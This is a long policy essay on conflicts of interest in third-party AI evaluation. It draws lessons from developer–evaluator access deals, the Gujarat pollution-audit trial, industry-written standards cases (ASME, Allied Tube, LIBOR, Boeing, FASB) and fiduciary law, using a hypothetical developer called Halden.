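A separate rule covers conversations with employees. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and mistakes, and a formal statement puts the company on record. But if Apollo can't access the logs, OpenAI can keep a true and important fact out of the report by declining to attest to it.

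Apollo had argued in September that meaningful outside testing requires access equivalent to an employee's, so it accepted less than it had asked for. It called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

### Will an invited evaluator publish bad news?

In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR criticised the small sample and the framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence, among other problems. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator, so an unfavourable finding doesn't always end an evaluator's relationship with a developer.

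METR is in a better position than most to publish one. It accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units companies use to meter the use of their models. In August it said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A firm that relied on Anthropic's fees would have taken a bigger risk by writing that review.

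Even METR depends on access, however. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood said they had edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their conclusions and said nothing else important to them had been removed. But they also admitted that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. This is rare direct evidence of how dependence can affect a sincere evaluator. Their reason to be gentle was public-spirited rather than financial, because they worried that a harsher report might lead to fewer investigations in future.

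A review's scope can also exclude an awkward question. Anthropic had left some evidence out of the risk report that METR criticised. METR had seen part of that evidence through other work, but stated that it did not review whether the omission was appropriate. For METR's separate *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several developers, participating companies approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose. However, METR designed that exercise to repeat periodically instead of following the companies' launch dates, which takes the decision about timing away from them.

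### What disclosure can fix

Evaluators have tried to settle some of these terms before negotiations begin. AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party assessments. Staufer and colleagues drew on 28 earlier works to list what an evaluation report should disclose, including who the auditor is, which resources it could use, how it protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the results. OpenAI endorsed part of this approach in September, when it said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose methods and conflicts of interest.

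Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse, as Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). In their experiment, students guessed the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who examined the jar more closely, advised the guessers. The guessers earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, but others earned more when it was high.

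Advisers with a reason to be honest suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers with an incentive to get a high guess suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 if the guesser did. The guesses averaged about $17 without disclosure and $18 with it. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3, but the advice was $4 higher. They earned less than guessers who hadn't been told.

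The researchers suggested two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect others to discount what they say, and they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. An AI evaluator could react the same way. After writing "Halden paid for this report" on the first page, it might feel it has done its duty and worry less about whether one attempt is enough.

Professional evaluators have reputations to protect, unlike students who advise a stranger about a jar of coins, and their readers include experts who can compare several reports. The experiment also tested only one kind of disclosure. Evaluators should disclose who paid them, but a reader who knows only that Halden paid for a report can't tell how far to adjust a score of 20%. Evaluators should also disclose the limits on their testing, which are much more useful to know. If a reader knows that the evaluator made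 one attempt at each network because its visit lasted five days, the reader can work out that ten independent attempts might have produced 89%.

### Pooled funds and assigned evaluators

Even with disclosure, the developer still chooses and pays the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate who pays from who evaluates without making taxpayers cover the cost. Under a pooled fund, developers pay an administrator they don't control, and the administrator selects and pays evaluators. Halden would owe the same amount whether it passed or failed, and it couldn't move its money to a more lenient firm.

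In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggested that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion would each contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent non-profit would run the fund. Evaluators would rotate after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

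Their plan still gives the industry two ways to influence evaluations. First, the Frontier Model Forum would convene the founding members and provide the initial money, and companies that contribute voluntarily can stop. Second, the fund would approve evaluation methods, with advice from industry, academics and non-profits. If Halden's engineers persuaded the fund to approve a single attempt per network, every evaluator it hired could use that weak test. Halden would have less influence over the tests if the fund only paid and assigned evaluators.

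The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American listed companies, has more secure funding. Congress created it in 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, and made listed companies pay an annual fee based on their market value. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the budget and the fee. A company can't reduce its payment in response to the PCAOB's criticism of its auditor.

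These fees pay for the PCAOB, but listed companies still choose their own auditors and pay them directly. The PCAOB is therefore a good precedent for collecting money from an industry, but not for assigning evaluators. Congress could copy the fee and also have the administrator assign the evaluators.

Assignment would be especially awkward for embedded evaluators, because few organisations can do this work and a random draw might send biosecurity experts to examine a training run. The administrator could draw only from evaluators with the right skills and let developers object on specific security grounds. Rotation also has a drawback, because a team that has spent four months learning OpenAI's systems will probably find more in the fifth month than a new team would.

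### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence on assigning and paying auditors comes from a study of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat already required certain factories to submit annual pollution audits, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

The researchers worked with the state regulator on 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years, in which auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent teams repeated a random sample of the measurements soon after the auditors' visits. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

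Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to wrongly report that a reading complied with the limit. Pollution from the factories under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

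This is strong evidence that the old arrangement corrupted the audits, since random assignment rules out the possibility that honest auditors ended up at dirtier factories. It doesn't show which reform made auditors more honest. The reason could be that factories no longer chose them, that they earned a steady fee, or that someone might check their readings. An AI programme that copied only the pooled fund might get a much smaller improvement.

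The regulator could also repeat a measurement at the same chimney and compare the result with a limit that the state had already set. The trial changed who chose and paid the auditor, but not the limit. AI evaluators could also repeat one another's tests, but they often have no equivalent limit to compare the results with. An administrator could assign Halden an honest auditor, pay it from a pool and check its work. If Halden's criteria still allowed only one attempt at each network, the auditor would correctly report a score of 20% and a pass.

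## What happened when other industries wrote their own tests?

The regulator in Gujarat could compare each chimney's emissions with a pollution limit that the factories hadn't written. In other industries, companies have helped write the limit, interpret it or take the measurements. Courts and official inquiries have examined several of these arrangements closely, usually after something went wrong.

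### A letter about boilers

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit, publishes a safety code for boilers that 46 American states had adopted by 1982. Volunteers from industry and government do much of the society's work. The code requires a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible point on a gauge, because a boiler that runs dry can explode.

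McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Its small competitor Hydrolevel sold one with a time delay, so that surging and bubbling water wouldn't shut the boiler down unnecessarily. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

According to Justice Blackmun (1982) in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp*, John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, then drafted a letter asking whether a device with a time delay would comply, and worded it to get a negative answer. The letter went out under the name of another McDonnell & Miller executive. ASME's staff routinely passed such questions to the chairman, so Hardin wrote the reply to a letter he had helped draft.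 He classed it as "unofficial", which meant he didn't have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed it without checking it.

The reply warned that a time delay could let the water fall to a dangerous level, but mounting the sensor higher can prevent this. If the water drops by two centimetres a minute and the delay lasts 30 seconds, for example, raising the sensor by one centimetre offsets the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code.

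James and Hardin did all this without changing the wording of the code. Anyone who gets to interpret "sufficiently" or "acceptable" in a rule about AI will have a similar opportunity.

ASME was slow to discover what had happened. When Hydrolevel complained, the society replied in 1972 that the code didn't forbid time delays, but added a warning about them that James had suggested. Customers stayed wary. After a newspaper article in 1974, ASME investigated and decided that all its officials had acted properly, because it hadn't found out that James had helped to write the original question. His role became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold off, for salvage value, everything except the lawsuit.

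The court also had unusually direct evidence of motive. In 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive had recommended keeping James because he was good at getting the bodies that write codes to "legislate" for the company's products. The executive called this a planned strategy and credited it with helping the company win more than 70% of the market.

The Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law even though James and Hardin hadn't been acting for its benefit. Blackmun reasoned that only ASME could supervise all its volunteers, and that a society liable only for conduct it had approved would have a reason to avoid finding out what they were doing. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, thought this unfair to a non-profit and pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code. The trial court had ordered ASME to pay more than $7 million, but the appeals court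 found the damages excessive and sent them back for recalculation. McDonnell & Miller had settled for $725,000.

ASME responded by publishing all written questions about its codes, along with its answers. In a few cases, its reviewers found and corrected technical errors. Publication would have shown Hydrolevel the damaging answer much sooner, but not who had drafted the question. To reveal that, ASME would also have needed James and Hardin to declare their interests. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) defends taking part in standards work despite such interests, as long as the parties are balanced, disclose their interests fully and act in good faith.

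### A packed meeting

The steel companies that kept plastic tubing out of the National Electrical Code acted much more openly. The National Fire Protection Association, another private body, revises the code every three years, and most American states adopt it as law. In 1980 Carlon wanted the code to allow its plastic tubing for electrical wires, a competitor to steel tubing. The association's expert panel approved the proposal, but the members still had to vote on it at their annual meeting.

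Anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote. At oral argument in the US Supreme Court case *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc* (1988), the lawyer for the steel company Allied Tube acknowledged that Allied had signed up 155 members for the meeting, including a sales director's wife. The steel side had 230 votes, and Carlon lost by 394 to 390.

If all 230 steel votes went against the tubing, the remaining voters favoured it by 390 to 164, or about 70%. Fewer than 800 of the association's 31,500 members voted, so the meeting was cheap to pack. Because anyone could join and vote, one company was able to overturn the experts' decision by paying for some memberships and travel, even though open membership sounds like a protection against industry control.

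The steel companies may still have been right about safety. Allied's lawyer cited scientific evidence that the plastic was dangerous in a fire, and Justice Antonin Scalia noted that, according to the jury, the companies really believed it was unsafe. Carlon's later appeals within the association failed, partly because the association's directors also had doubts. The association finally allowed the tubing in 1984, but only in buildings of up to three storeys.

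Carlon's lawyer, Fredric Yerman, accepted that steel companies could publish pamphlets and argue against the plastic, even with a commercial motive. He objected that they had replaced the consensus the association would otherwise have reached, though he conceded that no specific rule forbade what they did. One justice compared their conduct to clever campaigning in the Iowa caucuses. I find Yerman's distinction persuasive, because members can reject a self-interested argument but not 155 extra votes.

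The jury awarded Carlon $3.8 million, according to Judge Lumbard of the appeals court, and antitrust law then triples that sum. The trial judge threw out the verdict, reasoning that Allied had been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law generally permits. The appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision 7–2, according to Ballotpedia's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*.

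Even so, Carlon recovered only part of its loss, because it claimed damages only for the harm it suffered in the market independently of any government's decision to adopt the code. If an AI standards body excluded a rival's model in a similar way and a state then wrote the standard into law, the rival might have the most trouble recovering money in that state, where the standard did the most damage.

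### Banks and their own interest rate

The banks that supplied the data for LIBOR, the London Inter-Bank Offered Rate, had an interest in the result. LIBOR was a set of daily estimates of what large banks paid to borrow from one another without security. According to HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012), contracts worth at least $300 trillion referred to it. For each currency, a panel of up to 18 banks answered a hypothetical question about their own borrowing costs. A contractor for the British Bankers' Association discarded the highest and lowest answers and averaged the rest.

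The banks had two reasons to answer dishonestly. A bank that admitted to paying a high rate looked as if it was in trouble, so in a crisis banks were tempted to name a lower one. Each bank also held investments that gained or lost value when LIBOR moved.

Discarding the extreme rates gave less protection than it seemed to. Suppose eight banks submit rates of 2.00%, 2.01% and so on up to 2.07%, and the two highest and two lowest don't count. The average of the other four is 2.035%. If the bank that submitted 2.05% submits 2.00% instead, its rate no longer counts, but 2.01% now does, and the average falls to 2.025%. If that bank is due to pay interest at the average rate on $10 billion for three months, the false rate saves it about $250,000.

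In June 2012 the UK's financial regulator fined Barclays £59.5 million, and American authorities fined it $360 million. Barclays had taken its traders' requests into account when submitting rates, and managers had told staff to submit lower rates to avoid bad publicity. The bank had no specific controls on its submissions until December 2009, and its compliance department failed to deal with the problem all three times staff raised it.

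Outside oversight was weak too. A committee of the banking association was supposed to police LIBOR, but the banks that submitted rates were heavily involved in the committee, and its membership wasn't public. Submitting rates wasn't a regulated activity, so the regulator had to pursue Barclays indirectly, through its regulated business.

Martin Wheatley, the regulator who led the review, recommended making it one. He also wanted a new administrator, regular external audits of the banks and a rule that submitters support their figures with records of actual transactions. The UK government accepted all his recommendations. But Wheatley thought that banks should keep a significant role in producing the rate, and that suddenly replacing it could cause financial instability and many lawsuits.

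Wheatley's plan made lying riskier, but for many currencies and lengths of loan, banks lent so little that even an honest submitter had to guess. Wheatley knew this and proposed dropping the rates with the least data. Regulators eventually dropped all of them. According to LexisNexis' *UK Supreme Court quashes Hayes and Palombo LIBOR/Euribor convictions for jury misdirection* (2025), LIBOR had gone out of use by 2024. Rates calculated from real overnight transactions replaced it in the main currencies.

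The lack of a clear right answer also complicated the criminal cases. The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Supreme Court quashes City traders’ fraud convictions* recounts that the trader Tom Hayes served five and a half years for conspiring to rig LIBOR before the UK Supreme Court quashed his conviction in July 2025. *Supreme Court Judgment & Central Legal Errors* (2025), by the barristers' chambers 5SAH, explains that the trial judge had told the jury that a submission influenced by trading interests could never, as a matter of law, be an honest assessment. The Supreme Court held that the jury should have decided for itself whether such a submission was honest.

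The ruling was about whether the trial was fair, and it doesn't mean that the banks behaved well. But it shows how hard it can be to punish someone for a biased judgement if the rules allow a range of honest answers. An engineer who chose one attempt per network for Halden's cyberattack test could give a similar defence, and it might be true.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

Employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the work of deciding whether a new design meets America's aviation safety rules, though the manufacturers don't write those rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so the law lets it delegate. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed the employees who approved parts of its designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing also paid their salaries and decided on their promotions.

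Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with a new Airbus model. It also wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators, and had agreed to cut the price for Southwest Airlines by $1 million a plane if the MAX required such training. The plane had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered MCAS before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

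Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS malfunction within about four seconds, an assumption that had much the same effect as Halden's single attempt. In its final report of September 2020, the US House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the respondents in that role perceived undue pressure.

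In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities, concluded that the FAA didn't know enough about MCAS to properly judge Boeing's work on it. The FAA could have rejected the four-second assumption for MCAS, but it would first have needed to know how much depended on that assumption.

In January 2020 an advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary found the FAA's delegation system effective and recommended keeping it. Congress kept it but reformed it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual company employees who act for it, and companies face penalties for interfering with their work. Before delegating work on certain critical new features, the FAA must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave.

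That last change seems the most useful for AI, because it makes the regulator examine an important assumption before the company's own staff apply it. The protection of employees has worked less well. In February 2024 an expert panel that Congress set up under the reform reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit and reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough decisions.

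### Accountants who had to leave their firms

American accountants went further and made their rule-makers give up their old jobs. Until 1973, the Accounting Principles Board set the rules for company accounts. Its members worked part-time and kept their other jobs, many of them at accounting firms, so a member might have to vote on a rule that an important client disliked. In 1972, a study group led by Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, recommended a new body. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) began work the next year with seven full-time members, who had to cut ties with their former employers.

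This arrangement partly answers the argument that only industry has the expertise. FASB could appoint people who had spent decades in accounting firms, and they kept their knowledge when they left the firms. This would be harder in AI, where an experienced researcher might have to give up shares worth far more than any salary a standards body could pay.

The hardest test of FASB's independence was over stock options. Technology companies relied heavily on options as pay, giving employees the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Under a 1972 rule, a company usually recorded an option's cost as the difference between the share price on the day it granted the option and that fixed price. If both were $50, the cost was zero. But the right to buy a share for $50 at any time in the next ten years is worth something. If it is worth $15, a company that grants a million options has paid its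 staff $15 million without reporting any expense.

In 1993 the Financial Accounting Standards Board proposed that companies estimate the value of employee stock options and deduct it from their profits. Many companies objected, as did the largest accounting firms. They reasonably pointed out that the usual formulas assume the holder can sell the option, which employees generally can't do. But valuing the options at zero was also an estimate, and probably a worse one. Companies had an interest in keeping it, since the change would have reduced their reported profits.

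The companies no longer had employees on the board, so they went to Congress. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging FASB to drop the plan. The resolution wasn't binding, but Senator Joseph Lieberman, who led the campaign, also proposed a law that would have required the SEC to approve each new FASB standard. FASB dropped the plan at the end of the year. Its 1995 standard encouraged companies to deduct the value of options but let them report it in a note to the accounts instead. The board acknowledged that it had compromised to end a divisive dispute, not because this was the best accounting.

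Lieberman's proposal complicates the case for government supervision of standards bodies. A government veto could stop an industry-run body like SAFA from adopting a weak test, but a veto over an independent body would give companies a second place to lobby against a strict one. Requiring the agency to publish technical reasons for each veto would help, though it wouldn't stop a determined legislature.

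FASB succeeded only after Enron's collapse in 2001 made investors angry about misleading accounts. In 2002 Congress gave the board compulsory funding from listed companies, much like the fees that pay for the PCAOB, so it no longer relied on donations. In 2004 FASB required companies to deduct the cost of options. The House of Representatives passed a bill to limit the requirement, but the Senate never voted on it. The independent board eventually produced the stricter rule, but companies had delayed it by about ten years.

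### Where AI is different

People with a stake in the outcome were involved in all these cases partly because they knew the subject, and they did the most harm where outsiders couldn't easily see or check their choices. The most effective reform was probably replacing LIBOR with rates based on real transactions, which left very little to the banks' judgement.

AI evaluation can't copy that reform yet. A boiler has a gauge that anyone can read, and banks make overnight loans that an administrator can record. There are no comparable facts from which to calculate how dangerous an unreleased model is. Evaluators have to infer the danger from tests, and experts disagree about how many attempts a model should get or which harness to use. The evaluators are in much the same position as LIBOR submitters were when they had to estimate interest rates for loans that nobody had made.

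AI also has few leading developers, which could make lenient rules harder to challenge. Hydrolevel and Carlon went to court because a rule, or someone's reading of it, had cost them sales. If Halden and its main competitors agree on a test that is too easy, they all benefit and have no reason to sue. The people at risk from a cyberattack may never learn that the test allowed only one attempt. Antitrust law therefore protects much better against standards that shut out rivals than against standards that are too weak. Smaller developers might sue if they are shut out, as Carlon did, but public authorities or independent researchers would have to look for weak standards.

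The old remedies were also slow. The Supreme Court ruled on the boiler letter 11 years after Hardin wrote it, and on the packed meeting eight years after it was held. Frontier developers now release new models every few months, so a ruling that took two years would concern a model that few people still used. That makes it more important to check criteria before anyone relies on them. Frequent releases do have one advantage, because each new model gives a standards body a chance to correct a bad test, whereas the electrical code came up for revision only every three years.

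### How often do such arrangements fail?

These cases, like credit ratings before 2008, are well known because they went badly, so they can't show how often industry involvement leads to bad rules. ASME maintained more than 400 codes and standards, and Hardin's letter was one of tens of thousands of answers it gave in a typical year. The FAA relied on manufacturers' employees throughout a decade in which deaths on American airlines were extremely rare.

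But the known failures may also be only a small fraction of the total. ASME's investigators missed James's role, and without his testimony the letter might have been taken for an honest mistake. Suppose 1,000 standards bodies rely on industry members and five have had a public scandal. If every serious failure becomes public, 0.5% of them have failed. If only one in 50 does, the true figure is 25%. The court records don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

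The researchers in Gujarat avoided this problem by repeating a random sample of auditors' readings, whether or not anyone had complained. An AI standards body could have outsiders re-examine a random sample of its interpretations and test methods each year. The outsiders would need to know who drafted each one, because ASME's investigators missed that fact.

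## What does fiduciary law forbid, and whom does a delegate serve?

John James helped interpret ASME's boiler code while he worked for a company that sold boiler parts. ASME eventually had to pay for his conduct under antitrust law, but only because a competitor had lost sales. Fiduciary law applies directly to someone in James's position, whether or not anyone has lost money.

A fiduciary, such as a trustee or company director, is legally bound to act loyally for another person or for a stated purpose, and not for personal gain. If the people who set criteria for AI evaluations are fiduciaries, they must put their employers' interests aside when choosing those criteria, and a court can take away what they gain by disloyalty.

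### When a duty of loyalty begins

In *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Ltd* (2025), the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether car dealers are fiduciaries. The customers had bought cars on credit that the dealers arranged. The lenders paid the dealers commissions, which the customers either did not know about or knew of only as a possibility. The customers argued that a dealer who chooses a loan for someone owes that person loyalty, and that the lenders should therefore pay them the value of the commissions.

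The court disagreed and held that a fiduciary duty arises when someone takes on responsibility for another's property or affairs, and knows or ought to know that the other person can expect "single-minded loyalty". The promise can be explicit, or a court can infer it from the person's conduct. People who become trustees, company directors or partners make that promise by accepting the role, even if they have never thought about it.

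Trust and dependence alone do not create a fiduciary duty. The judges gave the example of a waiter who recommends a wine with a meal. The diner may rely on the advice, but doesn't expect the waiter to set aside the restaurant's interest in selling wine. Car buyers likewise know that a dealer wants to make a sale, and a dealer who offers to find them a good loan isn't agreeing to give up the profit on the car.

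One customer, Marcus Johnson, won anyway under a consumer credit statute that lets courts correct unfair relationships between lenders and borrowers. The UK Supreme Court noted that his dealer's commission was 55% of what he paid for the credit, and that the paperwork hid the dealer's tie to the lender. Whayman (2026), in *The Motor Finance Litigation Hopcraft v Close Brothers Ltd*, concludes that the statute has replaced fiduciary law in such cases. Legislators can likewise pass a statute to address conflicts of interest in AI evaluation without classifying anyone as a fiduciary.

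A director of an AI standards body would be a fiduciary, because directors owe loyalty to the organisation whose board they sit on. It is less clear whether an engineer on one of its working groups would be one. If the rules invite companies to send people to argue for the companies' positions, a court probably wouldn't infer that she had promised to do the opposite. That would change if she signed an undertaking to act only for the body's stated purpose. Contracts can also exclude a fiduciary duty, so the wording of a charter or membership agreement may decide whether a participant owes one.

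### The conflict rule and the profit rule

The conflict rule forbids a fiduciary from entering a position where their own interest may conflict with their duty, and the profit rule requires them to hand over any gain made from their position. Neither rule applies if the person they serve gives fully informed consent. Dennis Thompson defined a conflict of interest as a situation rather than an offence, but a fiduciary who is in that situation without consent is already in breach.

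The classic English case is *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held a lease of the profits of a market for a child. When the lease was running out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. Lord King found no fraud but still made him hold the lease for the child. He admitted that it might seem hard for the trustee to be "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". But he worried that if trustees could keep any lease that a landlord refused to renew for a child, they would have little reason to persuade the landlord to change his mind, and a court could rarely tell how hard they had tried.

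In *Meinhard v. Salmon* (1928), New York's highest court applied similar reasoning to two businessmen. Walter Salmon had a 20-year lease of a hotel on Fifth Avenue and managed it, and Morton Meinhard put up half the money. Shortly before the lease ended, the owner offered Salmon a new lease on a much larger site. Salmon took it through his own company and didn't tell Meinhard until afterwards. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that joint venturers owe each other "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive", and that Salmon should at least have given Meinhard the chance to compete. The court gave Meinhard almost half of the new venture. Three of the seven judges dissented, partly because they thought the joint venture covered only the old lease.

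*Boardman v Phipps* (1967) is the harshest of these cases. A family trust owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a badly run textile company. The trust's solicitor, Tom Boardman, joined with one of the beneficiaries to buy most of the other shares with their own money, using information they had obtained while representing the trust. They turned the company round, making about £47,000 for the trust and £75,000 for themselves. They had acted honestly, and the trust couldn't have bought the shares itself without a court's permission. But the House of Lords ordered them, by three votes to two, to hand over their profit because they hadn't obtained the trustees' informed consent. It allowed them to keep a generous payment for their work. The dissenters saw no realistic conflict between the men's interests and the trust's.

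In July 2024 a group of former company directors and colleagues asked the UK Supreme Court to relax the rule. They had worked for businesses that were helping a Georgian billionaire's family to recover his scattered assets after his death. While still in their posts, they disparaged their employers to the family. They then resigned, took the work for themselves and made $179 million. According to the judgment in *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), the trial judge let them keep 25% for their work and skill, which left about $134 million to pay, plus interest.

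The men wanted the courts to ask whether they would have made the same money without breaking any duty, for example by resigning earlier. All seven judges rejected their appeal in March 2025. Lord Briggs, writing for the majority, explained that a fiduciary's profit belongs to the person they serve from the moment the fiduciary receives it, so it doesn't matter what would have happened otherwise. He thought the certainty of losing the profit was the main deterrent to disloyalty, and the proposed test would weaken it.

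The profit must still be linked to the position. In Lord Briggs's examples, a director of a car company may keep what he wins betting on horses, but a director of a racing stable may not keep winnings from bets based on what he learned at work. The duty can also outlast the job. A director of a standards body who sees a confidential draft of next year's cyberattack test can't resign, sell her knowledge of it to Halden and keep the fee.

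The judges disagreed about the theory. Lord Leggatt thought that a causal test was already part of the law and that the men failed it, because they couldn't have made any of the money without using an opportunity that belonged to their employers. Wilde, in *Causation and the fiduciary ‘No Profit’ rule*, questions the court's approach and, at least in part, the outcome. Robert Stevens of Oxford thinks the outcome was clearly right but regrets the emphasis on deterrence. In his view, a fiduciary must hand over the profit simply because loyalty requires it. For AI, the two justifications support different reforms. If the rule exists to deter, a standards body could replace it with anything that deters equally well, such as large fines, but if it rests on loyalty, the body should still recover the money.

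### Impartiality and proper purpose

A fiduciary may serve several people who want different things. The UK Supreme Court explained in *Hopcraft* that a trustee who must choose which members of a family receive money is loyal to all of them if she decides impartially and has no stake in the choice.

Impartial decisions can still have unequal results. In the Court of Appeal's *Edge and Others v Pension Ombudsman and Another*, trustees had used a pension surplus to benefit working members but not retired ones. The Pensions Ombudsman thought this unfair, but the courts upheld the trustees' decision. Maitland Chambers' *Thomas Edge & Ors v Pensions Ombudsman* explains that anyone attacking such a decision must show that the trustees reached it improperly. A standards body could therefore adopt a test that costs small developers more than large ones, if its directors had considered the small developers'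 position and weren't trying to help anyone's employer.

Fiduciaries must also use each power only for its intended purpose. In *British Airways Plc v Airways Pension Scheme Trustee Limited* (2018), trustees had amended their scheme's rules to give themselves the power to grant extra pension increases. They wanted to help pensioners, and the amendment clause was broadly worded, but a majority of the Court of Appeal held the change invalid because the trustees' job was to run the scheme, not to redesign its benefits.

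The proper purpose rule covers cases that the conflict rule misses. Suppose a standards body has the power to set pass marks to protect the public from dangerous models. Its directors may not use that power to delay a foreign competitor or to please a government, even if none of them profits. Mixed motives are harder to judge, as when a director believes that a standard will make AI safer and also hopes that it will hurt a rival. Judges have disagreed about how important an improper motive must be before it invalidates a decision.

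### The union's trustees

A nominated board member may wonder whether she is allowed to represent the people who nominated her. The leading English answer comes from *Cowan and Others v. Scargill and Others*, decided in 1984 but usually cited as 1985, the year it appeared in the law reports. The National Coal Board and the National Union of Mineworkers had each appointed half of the trustees of the mineworkers' pension scheme. The union's trustees, led by its president, Arthur Scargill, refused to approve an investment plan unless the fund stopped increasing its overseas investments and avoided industries that competed with coal.

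Scargill argued that a healthy coal industry was in the beneficiaries' own interests because it would be good for miners. But many beneficiaries had retired or were the widows and children of miners, and the judge, Sir Robert Megarry, thought any benefit to them too remote. According to Pensions World (2016), he held that the trustees had to act in the best interests of present and future beneficiaries, which normally meant their best financial interests. A digest of *Cowan v Scargill and Others* adds that he found the union's trustees were carrying out union policy, despite their assertions to the contrary.

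Later lawyers have criticised the financial part of this ruling. Trusts and Estates' *Revisiting Cowan v Scargill* reports that some critics see no legal authority for a ban on ethical considerations. It also reports that the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, has suggested that the decision could be disregarded. *The shortform best interests duty* (2018) calls a literal duty to pursue "best interests" imprecise and unworkable. The lawyers James and Pickford describe a case about a merchant navy pension fund in which the High Court considered whether trustees could also take account of the sponsoring employers' interests. The court approved a plan that asked former sponsors to help pay off the fund's deficit.

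These criticisms widen what a trustee may consider on the beneficiaries' behalf, but they don't allow her to take orders from whoever nominated her. The directors of an AI standards body may consider developers' costs, because nobody will run a test that is too expensive, but they must not vote for a cheaper test to save one director's employer money.

American law on workplace benefits is less strict about people who hold two positions. An employer can help run its employees' pension or health plan and still pursue its own business interests in other decisions. In *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000), the US Supreme Court explained that a fiduciary with "two hats" must wear only one at a time, and must wear the fiduciary one when making fiduciary decisions. An executive may therefore save the company money by cutting future pension benefits, but not by refusing a claim that the plan covers.

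The facts of *Pegram* show how much depends on classifying the decision. Cynthia Herdrich's doctor made her wait eight days for a scan at a clinic run by the doctor's own medical group, and her appendix burst in the meantime. The doctors owned the group and shared in what it saved. Herdrich argued that this arrangement breached a fiduciary duty. The court ruled against her because the doctor's choice mixed medical judgement with a decision about what the plan covered, and Congress hadn't meant to treat such mixed decisions as fiduciary ones. (She had separately won $35,000 for malpractice.)

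Setting AI evaluation criteria also mixes different kinds of decision, so a developer could argue that its nominee was giving a technical opinion when she said that one attempt per network was enough. A charter can rule out that argument by stating that every vote on criteria is a fiduciary decision. It can do little about the larger problem, which is that a person who acts in two roles has the same salary, colleagues and shares in both.

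### Joan Pell's vote

Joan Pell, a hypothetical engineer, works for Halden and owns some of its shares. She is also a director of a non-profit company that sets tests for AI models. Under its charter, the company exists to protect the public from dangerous models, and each of four developers may nominate one of its nine directors. The board is about to vote on a stricter pass mark for the cyberattack test. A model would pass only if it broke into fewer than 10% of the simulated networks, instead of fewer than 50%. Pell knows from Halden's internal tests that its next model breaks into about 20%. The other eight directors are evenly split.

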